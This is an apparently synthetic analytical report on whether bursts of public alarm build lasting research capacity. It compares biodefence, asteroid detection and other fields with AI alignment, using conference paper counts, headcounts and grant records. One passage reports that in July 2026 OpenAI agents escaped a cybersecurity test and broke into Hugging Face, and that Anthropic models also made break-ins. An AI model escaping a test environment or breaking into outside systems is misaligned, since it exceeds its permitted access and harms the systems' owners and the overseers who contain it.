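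Much of the early money went into buildings and organisations. *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a review of the work of the NIH's infectious disease institute, lists at least 60 major initiatives between 2002 and 2004, including eight regional research centres and the construction of two national and nine regional laboratories for dangerous microbes. Thirteen regional laboratories eventually received federal construction grants, according to *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs*. The buildings outlasted the centres, which the NIH stopped funding in 2014. Boston University finished one of the national laboratories in 2008, but local opposition and safety reviews delayed its work on the most dangerous viruses until 2018.

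Congress also gave biodefence a legal basis. *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research* describes the Project BioShield Act of 2004, which was meant to improve drugs and vaccines against attacks, and a 2006 law that led to a permanent agency, BARDA. The 2006 law also covered natural epidemics and accidents, so BARDA could move to other problems when fear of anthrax faded. It spent $959 million on antibiotics between 2010 and 2019. The laboratories could also take on other problems, and the national laboratory in Galveston, Texas, tested Hotez's SARS vaccine in animals.

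#### The cost to other microbiology

Many microbiologists thought the expansion had come at their expense. In March 2005 Richard Ebright of Rutgers University organised an open letter to the NIH's director, and more than 750 scientists signed it. The letter compared the number of grants from the infectious disease institute in 1996–2000 with the number from 2001 to January 2005. Grants for six diseases of biodefence interest, including anthrax and plague, rose from 33 to 497. Grants for other disease-causing microbes fell 27 percent, from 627 to 457, and those for harmless microbes scientists use as models fell 41 percent, from 490 to 289.

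The second period is almost a year shorter than the first, which exaggerates the losses. Per year, the falls are about 11 percent for other disease-causing microbes and 28 percent for models. The NIH's leaders replied that Congress had provided the biodefence money in addition to the usual budget, so it had not come out of other grants. Even if that is true, scientists could still have moved into biodefence. If a specialist in harmless bacteria applied for anthrax money instead, the number of grants for harmless bacteria would fall even if the NIH had not cut that budget.

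Output also failed to keep pace with spending. *Pathogen Security* summarises a study by Dias and colleagues, who counted papers per million dollars of funding before and after 2002. The figure fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola. It also fell from 26 to 17 for *Klebsiella*, a common hospital bacterium that the new security laws did not cover. Relative to *Klebsiella*, output per dollar fell by about 73 percent for anthrax and 34 percent for Ebola. Security rules probably caused part of this, as did the cost of new laboratories and of vaccine development, which yields few papers for the money. Dias and colleagues acknowledged that their data were uncertain.

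The expansion may even have increased the danger it was supposed to reduce, because each new laboratory gives more people access to dangerous microbes. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory who died before trial, had sent the letters. Measuring growth by staff and buildings would count this added risk as growth.

### The search for dangerous asteroids

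In July 1994 astronomers watched more than twenty fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crash into Jupiter and leave dark marks, some as wide as the Earth. That same week a committee of the US House of Representatives directed NASA to plan a ten-year search for large comets and asteroids that might hit the Earth. A NASA working group had proposed a network of search telescopes, the Spaceguard Survey, two years earlier.

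Funding grew slowly. NASA was spending about $1 million a year on the search and did not formally adopt a target until 1998, when it set out to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre wide within ten years. More publicity that spring may have helped. Astronomers briefly thought an asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, and Hollywood released two films about impacts. The search cost about $3 million a year by 1999, five years after the Jupiter collision, and about $4 million by 2004. The programme met its target around 2010, a few years late.

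In 2005, Congress set NASA the harder target of finding 90 percent of objects at least 140 metres wide by the end of 2020, but it provided little money for the work. The budget was still about $4 million in 2009, and NASA had found only around 40 percent of the objects by the deadline.

On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The shock wave broke thousands of windows and injured about 1,500 people. NASA's budget for near-Earth objects doubled from $20 million to $40 million the following year, then reached about $75 million in 2018 and around $140 million in 2023. The meteor probably had less influence on this growth than these figures suggest. The budget had already risen fivefold between 2009 and 2012 because President Obama wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid, and NASA requested the doubling as part of a related plan to capture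 one. Much of the later money paid for DART, a spacecraft that deliberately hit a small asteroid in 2022 and changed its orbit, and for a space telescope that NASA has committed to launching by June 2028.

Management lagged behind the budget. In 2014 NASA's inspector general found that a single executive oversaw a loose collection of projects whose funding had grown tenfold in five years. NASA opened a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016.

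The asteroid case helps separate the effect of attention from the effect of danger, because a collision on Jupiter does not make one on Earth more likely. A formal target took four years and the sums involved were small, which suggests that attention alone had a modest effect. Astronomers and a few interested members of Congress kept the proposal alive between bursts of attention.

### Six cases side by side

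The table rates the six fields on four features that might explain why capacity lasts. One of these, an organised constituency, is a group outside the funding agency that keeps asking for funding.

| Field and alarm | Did the threat persist? | Organised constituency? | Legal mandate? | Permanent posts? | Did capacity last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS, 1980s | Yes | Yes, patients and activists | Yes, from 1993 | Yes | Yes, for over 30 years |
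| Climate, 1988 | Yes | Yes, but also strong opponents | Yes, from 1990 | Yes | Yes, until the cuts of 2025 |
| Energy, 1973 | No, oil became cheap | Partly, mainly the nuclear industry | Yes, from 1977 | Yes | Mostly not |
| SARS, 2003 | No cases after 2004 | No, only a few specialists | No | Few | Only a small part |
| Biodefence, 2001 | Unclear | Yes, security agencies and contractors | Yes, from 2004 | Yes | Yes, for over ten years |
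| Asteroids, 1994 and 2013 | Yes | Small but persistent | Yes, from 2005 | Few before 2016 | Yes, and it grew |

Whether the threat persisted best matches the outcomes. Energy and SARS research shrank after the danger receded, while AIDS, climate and asteroid research dealt with continuing dangers. Biodefence is harder to classify because nobody has repeated the anthrax letters on that scale, but officials could never declare the risk of an attack over, as health officials could when SARS stopped spreading. Funding may therefore depend on whether anyone can plausibly declare the problem over.

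Legal mandates and permanent posts fit the outcomes less well. Energy research had a cabinet department, national laboratories and thousands of permanent staff, and still lost most of its budget. Asteroid detection lasted for two decades with hardly any permanent posts and, until 2005, no legal mandate. These cases count against the simple theory that permanent posts make growth last, although the ratings are too coarse to show whether posts slowed the decline in energy research. An organised constituency fits the outcomes almost as well as a persistent threat, but the two are hard to separate because a continuing danger gives people a reason to stay organised.

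Comparisons of diseases offer some further support. Kagan and colleagues grouped nine diseases by how publications rose and fell. One group contained HIV, hepatitis B, hepatitis C and influenza in general, and the other contained SARS, MERS, Ebola, swine flu and avian flu. The diseases in the first group cause illness every year, while most of those in the second occur in outbreaks. Funding is divided similarly. *The allocation of US$105 billion in global funding from G20 countries* counted $105 billion for infectious disease research from 2000 to 2017, of which HIV received 40 percent and Ebola about 1 percent.

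A persistent threat is not enough to sustain growth, though. COVID-19 still circulates, but vaccine grants collapsed once the first vaccines had made it less deadly. Fleming and colleagues found that grants for influenza vaccines also shrank, although influenza returns every winter. Energy research fell after 2009 even though oil was expensive. In each case, people may have felt that the emergency had passed while the underlying problem remained.

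#### What six cases can prove

Very little, as a simple calculation shows. Count four of the six fields as having lasted and two as not. There are 15 ways to choose two fields out of six, so a feature that has nothing to do with lasting growth, but happens to be missing from exactly two fields, will match the outcomes perfectly one time in 15. The chance that at least one of n such features matches, if they are independent of one another, is

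1 − (14/15)ⁿ.

The chance is about 24 percent for four features and rises to about 50 percent for ten, which is a number of features that anyone who reads enough history can think of.

The real comparison is even weaker, because whoever fills in such a table already knows which fields lasted. They could easily call the biodefence threat persistent because the money continued, or have called the nuclear industry a strong constituency if energy research had survived. Deciding which fields lasted also takes judgement, since SARS research kept more money than it had before 2003. The six fields are also not independent, because all of them depended heavily on the US Congress, and biodefence and SARS research both began to grow near the end of the NIH doubling.

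Choosing fields that shrank does not remove selection bias either. Journalists wrote about the decline of SARS research because COVID-19 made it look like a terrible mistake. If no second SARS virus had appeared, few people would remember the abandoned vaccine, and some would regard the cuts as sensible. A fairer test would start from a list of alarms compiled without knowing what followed, such as the media storms that Walgrave and colleagues identified. Researchers could discard the storms unrelated to any research field and trace funding and staff for the rest over ten years. That would include forgotten alarms, which histories of successful fields leave out.

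## Counts of alignment researchers and papers around each spike

Public alarm about AI has surged three times since 2014, and only the first surge is old enough for a ten-year follow-up. Most of the paper and staff counts that might show a lasting effect begin after that surge.

### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in *The Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be a historic mistake. That year the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how such machines might escape human control. Elon Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". At the end of 2015 Musk and others announced OpenAI, with $1 billion in promised funding. In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) tracks British press coverage of these warnings.

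The people giving the warnings were very famous, but they received little coverage. Nerlich found about 200 articles in British newspapers between 2007 and June 2023 that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". In English-language news as a whole, coverage began to rise only around 2017. The search probably missed some earlier coverage, because Musk's phrase was "existential threat".

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) paid online workers to label more than 8,000 *New York Times* paragraphs published between 1986 and mid-2016. The share of AI articles that mentioned a loss of human control had more than tripled since the 1980s, but the workers found only 231 mentions in thirty years. The Conversation reports that AI was practically absent from newspaper articles about the apocalypse through 2015.

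It is hard to say how fast this spike faded because the *New York Times* data stop in mid-2016 and Nerlich describes no peak in 2014 or 2015.

### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) finds that a group of news sites published an average of 132 articles about AI a month in the six months before the release and 842 a month afterwards.

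On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak about the dangers of AI. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

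Much of the extra coverage was about other things. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish articles, finds that articles about short-term risks increased far more in 2023 than articles about long-term risks, and that most articles made no central argument about risk. But The Conversation found that 2023 was the first year in which more apocalypse articles mentioned AI than nuclear weapons.

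The public seems to have been less interested than the press. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023. Trippenbach and Scala's team argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead, so they may have been inclined to emphasize this result. Google's relative index can also hide a small rise.

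This spike faded within months. Searches about existential risk from AI rose in the spring of 2023 and had fallen back by the autumn. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described the episode as something people had moved on from, an impression rather than a measurement, but one that agrees with the search data. However, the search index for "AI safety" also jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high for eight weeks and dropped back on 2 August, with no obvious event to explain either change.

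### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models at about the same time. That month, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development.

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before his shares would have vested, and that his post had over 115 million views on 9 September. Forlini (2026), in *Fortune*, gave more than 150 million on 10 September, and the technology blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree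 With Jacob*, gave 169 million on 13 September. The post therefore gained roughly 35 million views between the first two dates and only about 19 million in the next three days. The news coverage it set off could continue even though viewing had slowed sharply.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's message with a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon reached an audience already hostile to the industry, because most Americans had turned against new data centres that spring. He also points to cascades, which almost arbitrary events can start and in which people take up a belief because they see that others have. PBS connected the resignation to the summer's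 break-ins.

If luck and data centres explain much of the difference between Sharma's audience and Coxon's, attention rose much more than the danger did in September, as it did during the American drought of 1988. The Coxon spike would then be unusually useful for measuring the effects of publicity. The break-ins make those effects somewhat harder to isolate, because they gave students and donors a new reason to act only weeks before Coxon resigned.

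Several of Coxon's former colleagues supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Within two days, Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

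The backlash was just as quick. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw Hubinger's post, weeks before Anthropic was due to go public, as either a public relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Forlini complained that Coxon had left readers anxious without telling them what to do. The Daily Wire, a conservative site, attacked "AI hysteria". The software engineer Bryan Cantrill wrote a reply called "The contagion of fear", which Willison shared on his popular programming blog. The first political reactions came from both parties, as they did for climate research in 1990, and none of this shows that AI safety has become a partisan issue.

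The alarm had probably not faded completely by December 2026. The October and November issues of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* cover fears of AI-driven cyberattacks, the success of candidates who favoured AI regulation in the midterm elections, and lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control. An advocacy group would write about AI risk even when public attention was low, but elections and lawsuits get wide coverage. As with AIDS after 1981, new events kept drawing attention, so it is hard to separate what remained of the September spike from fresh attention.

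### Counting safety papers

Two analyses completed in 2026 count safety papers at the main AI conferences. One covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. It used a language model to assign each paper, based on its title and abstract, to one of four categories: safety, ethics and fairness, reliability and explanation, or general capabilities. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) does much the same for 69,290 papers from between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences, including those three and others on language processing and AI ethics.

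| Year | Safety papers, three conferences | Share of accepted papers | Safety papers, ten conferences | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 126 for both years | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | (see 2021) | (see 2021) |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
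| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

The two counts agree closely, but they could easily share the same mistakes because they have three conferences in common, use nearly the same four classes and rely on DeepSeek language models.

Silva and Oduro tested their labels more thoroughly. They first kept any paper that might concern safety or ethics, then removed those in which the concern was only a side note. This cut 3,172 possible safety papers to 2,182. A model from another developer agreed with the first-stage decision to keep or drop a paper 98 percent of the time. It agreed 85 percent of the time on whether safety or ethics was at least an equal aim of the paper, but two models would often agree on this by chance, because 77 percent of the papers passed the test. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One author then judged 131 disagreements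 between the models and sided with the study's labels in 96.

The definition of safety matters more than these errors. Silva and Oduro count work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and leave out most research on reliability. Their first stage classified as safety only 27 percent of the 1,882 papers that an earlier study by Roytburg and Miller had called safety. The totals are therefore a poor measure of the field's size, but a count that uses one definition throughout can still show when the field grew.

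An older count, *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), covers the years after the 2014 and 2015 warnings. It searched publication databases for keywords and found a significant increase in research from 2015. The count included fairness, privacy and explainable AI, and much of the growth came from efforts to explain what AI models do. The most common keywords included decision trees and fuzzy systems, which have little to do with superintelligence. Machine learning was also spreading into medicine and transport in those years, which created a practical demand for explanations.

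By contrast, in the narrower count, only 9 of the 2,701 papers accepted at the three conferences five years after *Superintelligence* were about safety. The count leaves out some of the field's work, which appeared in blog posts, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations, had decided not to publish most of its research. Still, if the early warnings drew many researchers into alignment, few of them were publishing at the main conferences by 2019.

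### The jump from 2023 to 2024

Safety papers at the three conferences rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024. The timing is consistent with an effect of publicity. ICLR takes submissions in the autumn of the previous year, ICML in January or February, and NeurIPS in May. Researchers had therefore submitted almost every paper in the 2023 count before the extinction statement, and the 2024 count is the first to consist entirely of papers finished after it. Because of these deadlines, any effect of Coxon's resignation will barely show before the 2027 conferences.

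Conference growth explains only a small part of the jump. The three conferences accepted 35 percent more papers in 2024 than in 2023. If safety's share had not changed, that growth would have produced about 136 safety papers, 35 more than in 2023. The other 234 additional papers came from the increase in safety's share. By the same calculation, conference growth accounts for 56 of the 420 extra papers at Silva and Oduro's ten conferences.

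Better language models are a stronger rival explanation. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, and that same year Meta released its Llama models, which university laboratories could download and study. A doctoral student could now test how a capable chatbot behaves, try to break its safeguards or look inside a similar model. Silva and Oduro's data fit this explanation. Between 2020 and 2025, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and related work fell from 56 to 33 percent of safety papers, while work on attacking, restricting and evaluating models rose from 18 to 60 percent.

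Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences since 2019, 657 are mainly about interpretability and 457 about methods of alignment training. Only 34 are mainly about scheming and deception, and 9 about control, which means keeping a model safe even if it is trying to cause harm. If frightening news had been the main cause of the growth in safety papers, one might expect scheming and control, the topics in the news, to have grown most. Alarm could still have drawn some researchers to interpretability and alignment training, since newcomers often choose a problem on which they can make progress quickly.

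Part of the jump also comes from how the classes are defined. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, a paper on fooling a narrow image classifier counts as reliability, while one on fooling a language model counts as safety. A specialist in such attacks who switched from images to chatbots in 2023 would therefore have become a safety researcher in these figures, perhaps without having read anything about extinction. The specialist's subject would have changed, but by less than the change of class implies. Relabelling in the stricter sense, where old work gets a new opening sentence, is harder to detect because a model given only abstracts will count that work as safety research.

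#### Ethics papers as a comparison

AI ethics is a rough comparison group, because its researchers publish at the same conferences. Silva and Oduro put ethics papers at 5 to 7 percent of accepted papers throughout, after rounding. The number of ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and their share rose from 4.6 to 6.0 percent. Safety's share grew about thirteenfold over the same years and overtook that of ethics in 2025.

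A general rise in concern about AI is therefore unlikely to explain the growth in safety papers. Short-term harms such as bias and misinformation also received heavy coverage in 2023, at least in Sweden, yet ethics research grew only a little faster than the conferences. But comparing safety with ethics cannot separate the effect of publicity about catastrophic risk from that of better models, which probably opened up more new experiments in safety than in ethics. Some researchers may also have moved from ethics to safety, which would exaggerate the difference in growth. A better comparison would be a technical subject that language models transformed without causing public alarm, such as machine translation.

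#### After the publicity faded

Safety's share rose by 2.6 percentage points in 2024, then by another 1.9 in 2025 and 2.3 in 2026. The later increases were close to the 2024 jump, although the public was paying much less attention to extinction for most of that time. The pattern resembles the faster growth in the earlier example of a field of 500 people and shows no sign of a short-lived pulse.

How much of this growth exceeds the old trend depends on the year the trend starts from. From 2019 to 2023, the share grew by an average of 46 percent a year. At that rate, it would have reached 4.8 percent in 2026, compared with the actual 8.3 percent. But there were only nine papers in 2019, and starting from 2020 instead gives growth of 29 percent a year and a projected share of 3.3 percent. So about 430 to 600 of the 999 papers in 2026 are above the old trend. This excess reflects the combined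 effect of everything that changed in 2023, including the models, funding and publicity.

This continued growth could mean that the spike built lasting capacity, since students who chose alignment in 2023 would be publishing regularly by 2026. But the growth could equally have come from each new generation of models giving researchers more to study.

### Headcounts and new organisations

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2022 that the field had 300 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates about 600 and 500 for 2025. The total grew from 400 to about 1,100 in three years, but the technical workforce, which includes alignment researchers, only doubled.

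McAleese listed organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then made what he calls an intuitive guess at the number of full-time equivalents in each. He put Anthropic at 40, Google DeepMind at 30 and OpenAI at 15, which readers found surprisingly low. One thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said it had 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. The researcher also noted that the list omits safety work done under other names and many Chinese groups, some of which do call their work safety. The figures for policy groups are probably too high, because some of their staff work on unrelated questions.

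The estimates for earlier years are much less reliable. McAleese assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025, so the count includes 30 people at DeepMind from 2010, the year it was founded. This gives about 50 technical FTE for 2015. A reader who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30, and McAleese agreed that the figure was too high. The resulting curve, which grows by 21 percent a year, cannot show what happened after any particular spike.

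One comparison is more useful because McAleese made a projection before ChatGPT existed. That 2022 projection implied 484 technical FTE in 2025, and the new estimate was 604. If the projection approximates C₀(t), the size the field would have reached anyway, the difference of 120 is a rough estimate of its extra growth. Some of the 120 must come from organisations that McAleese overlooked in 2022 and later found. As with the papers, the rest could be due to the AI models as well as the publicity.

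The founding dates in McAleese's tables avoid the problem of guessing past staff numbers. Counted in two-year periods, they give the following.

| Founded | Technical groups | Non-technical groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 1 | 4 |
| 2015–2016 | 5 | 2 |
| 2017–2018 | 3 | 6 |
| 2019–2020 | 3 | 5 |
| 2021–2022 | 23 | 6 |
| 2023–2024 | 25 | 18 |

The surge in technical groups began two years before the public alarm of 2023 and barely accelerated afterwards. Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center all date from 2021, so the pause letter and the extinction statement did not start this growth. Non-technical groups tripled from one period to the next, roughly as one would expect if public alarm mainly created demand for policy work and campaigning. The new ones include Pause AI, ControlAI and the European AI Office.

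Founding dates are also an imperfect measure. McAleese compiled the list in 2025, so groups that opened after the early warnings and soon closed are probably missing, and for some university groups the date may only be when a professor was hired. The groups also differ greatly in size, so the counts of 23 and 25 new groups need not mean equal growth in staff. The British government's AI Security Institute, which opened in late 2023, has 50 technical FTE on the list, more than any other organisation. It is the best candidate for technical capacity that the 2023 spike helped create, but GPT-4 is a competing explanation, since officials had seen the model as well as the headlines.

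### Growth from outside the field

Most of the new papers come from people with no visible link to the organisations on lists like McAleese's. The three-conference classification included a search of the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for dedicated safety organisations, training programmes and funders. The search found such links in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, and in 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, or 16 percent. Correcting for the estimated tenth of links that the search missed would raise the 2026 share only to about 17 percent.

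Papers from dedicated safety organisations increased thirtyfold, while papers from everyone else rose from 4 to about 800. Headcounts of safety organisations therefore increasingly leave out the people who write most of the conference papers, and paper counts include many authors who may work on safety only part-time.

A professor with a university salary can contribute to lasting growth by continuing to work if a donor loses interest and by training students for decades. But the same professor can leave the field as easily as he or she entered it. After SARS, many virologists wrote a few papers on it and went back to other diseases. One could check for this by counting how many of the people who first published a safety paper in 2024 were still publishing them in 2027 or 2028.

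The depth of the new work is uncertain too. Silva and Oduro say that safety papers became more committed to the subject as their number grew, which counts against the idea that most newcomers just add a fashionable sentence. However, 37 percent of the abstracts name no harm that the research is meant to prevent. Some of these papers are basic research. For example, a paper on how a model stores facts may turn out to be useful for detecting deception. Others are probably ordinary machine learning that the rules count as safety.

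The mix of topics looks worse than the total number of papers. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) make up 72 percent of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted. Control, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3 percent, although companies and campaigners often cite these dangers as the reason for safety research. About 94 percent of the papers rely on automated scores, which make it easy to publish quickly. *Safetywashing* described the problem that such scores may measure general capability as much as safety. Silva and Oduro have a different objection, that the field neglects harm to people, particularly Black people, and only 8 of the papers mention race.

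Counting only conference papers overstates the neglect of control and scheming, because AI companies and independent groups publish much of that research in reports and online. The categories are also uncertain. The three-conference classification has 55 papers mainly on dangerous capabilities, while Silva and Oduro find 11 in a larger collection, though theirs stops a year earlier. Even allowing generously for both problems, most of the growth since 2023 has been in subjects that an ordinary machine-learning laboratory can study with its existing skills and a downloaded model. Such laboratories can join quickly because they need little help from the field's few experienced mentors, but for the same reason they may never learn which problems those mentors think are most urgent.

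## Grant records: who paid for alignment research and why

Grant records are more informative than counts of papers or staff, which cannot show why a field grew. The records give the amount and date of each commitment, and donors often explain their decisions. Those explanations need some caution, since few donors would say that a headline influenced them, but the dates alone rule out some claims about cause and effect.

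### Elon Musk's gift of 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity then run by volunteers, held an AI conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter asking for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it, as did DeepMind's founders. Elon Musk then pledged $10 million to FLI. According to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, he said he agreed with leading AI researchers that safety was important.

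Musk thus credited experts rather than the press. He had also been warning about AI since the summer of 2014, when he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so he helped cause the coverage and was not simply persuaded by it. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* also connects the growth of Bostrom's institute with the book. A book and a conference are more plausible causes of the gift than the few newspaper articles published then.

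The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applications. Musk's contribution to this round was capped at $6 million, which FLI had to spread evenly over three years. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later became the field's largest donor, added $1,186,000 because good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded, as its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains. The announcement put the awards at about $7 million, while FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million.

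The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a research centre shared by Oxford and Cambridge. Many of the others provided about $60,000 a year, less than a graduate student costs, for three years. FLI had told finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance. Some strong applicants withdrew, and Open Philanthropy suspected that budget pressure was one reason relatively few winners worked on deep learning, the technique behind today's models.

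After 18 months, recipients had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and taken part in 87 workshops, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Open Philanthropy thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine others were promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme. Eight grants went to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, who would probably have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had low confidence in these judgements and had become more worried about applicants relabelling their work. Its doubts are more credible because, as a co-funder, it had an interest in a good result.

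Nobody seems to have traced all 37 recipients since, so the share who still work on safety is unknown. Judging by the better-known careers, people who already cared about the subject tended to stay. Paul Christiano and Owain Evans had both worked on AI risk before the award. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, and Evans went on to lead a group that studies deception in language models. Established academics have a more mixed record. Percy Liang of Stanford, another recipient, later created Cybench, a test of AI hacking ability that Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists among its successes. Manuela Veloso, who won a grant for work on AI that explains its decisions, left Carnegie Mellon in 2018 to run AI research at the bank JPMorgan. Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in 2024.

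One of the smallest awards, $49,310 to AI Impacts, had an unusually long effect. AI Impacts studies the future course of AI. Together with another small grant, the award paid a part-time researcher until September 2016, according to *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015). The project survived and received $250,000 from one donor in 2022 and $341,000 from another in 2023.

The open letter may also have influenced government funding. Partly because of it, an official at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) contacted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who persuaded the agency to include language similar to the letter's in a call for proposals. Open Philanthropy also wondered whether press interest had contributed to a US military programme on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence of a link. If press interest did contribute, that would help account for the surge in papers on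 explanation after 2015.

### The founding of OpenAI

Musk's other commitment in 2015 was to OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that he, Sam Altman and others founded that December. Donors eventually paid about $130 million of the promised $1 billion. Altman had written in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In an email to Musk that May, which a lawsuit later made public, he argued that nobody could stop AI from being developed, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first.

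OpenAI contributed to alignment research from the start. Christiano and Dario Amodei worked there on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In 2017, Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI, more than four times FLI's whole first round, partly to gain influence over OpenAI. Former OpenAI staff then founded Anthropic, which now employs many alignment researchers.

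But the same training method made chatbots useful enough to sell, and ChatGPT pushed Google and other companies to release products faster. Google already owned DeepMind and had invented the type of neural network that these models use, so capable chatbots would probably have appeared without OpenAI, though perhaps later. If OpenAI brought them forward by two years, researchers got realistic systems to study sooner but have two fewer years to prepare for dangerous ones. Counting OpenAI's safety staff as added research capacity doesn't account for that lost time.

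### New money in 2023

Several new sources of money appeared around the second spike.

| Source | Announced in 2023 | Sum | First stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation | February | $20 million | Two years of grants for safe machine learning |
| British government | March and April | £100 million | A taskforce on large AI models |
| Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI companies | October | $10 million | Better tests of models' dangers |
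| OpenAI | December | $10 million | Outside research on controlling stronger models |

The NSF programme came too early for that spring's alarm to have caused it. The agency published its call a month before the pause letter, and planning had probably begun before ChatGPT appeared. A quarter of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which had for years wanted more government research on safety. The second and last planned round closed in January 2024, so scientists who won grants needed another source of money to continue, as coronavirus researchers did a few years after SARS.

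Publicity is more likely to have influenced the British taskforce, though it probably redirected the money rather than created it. Ministers announced the taskforce before the pause letter, mainly to build British expertise in large models and spread their use. In June, after the extinction statement, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth was a technology investor who had just written a widely read article on the race towards "God-like AI". The taskforce turned to studying the risks of the most advanced models, and that November it became the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Private warnings and GPT-4 itself may have mattered as much as the headlines. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in May.

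The institute has the features that favour lasting growth under the stock-and-flow model. It employs permanent staff, and by 2026 it was funding outside researchers through the Alignment Project. But ministers created it without an Act of Parliament, so a later government could close it fairly easily.

The companies gave much less, and their funding was more plainly a response to scrutiny. The Frontier Model Forum announced its fund a week before the British government's safety summit. The fund was still making grants two years later, when the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025) named 11 recipients of more than $5 million. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team behind its own grants.

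*A genealogy of AI safety*, a study of the field's papers and money, finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen national bodies joined a field that had depended on one donor. This may be the most important financial change to coincide with a spike in media attention. The study's totals call for caution, though, because they show about $1 million in interpretability grants, while Open Philanthropy gave the research group EleutherAI $2.6 million for interpretability in November 2023 alone.

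### Donors who came before the headlines

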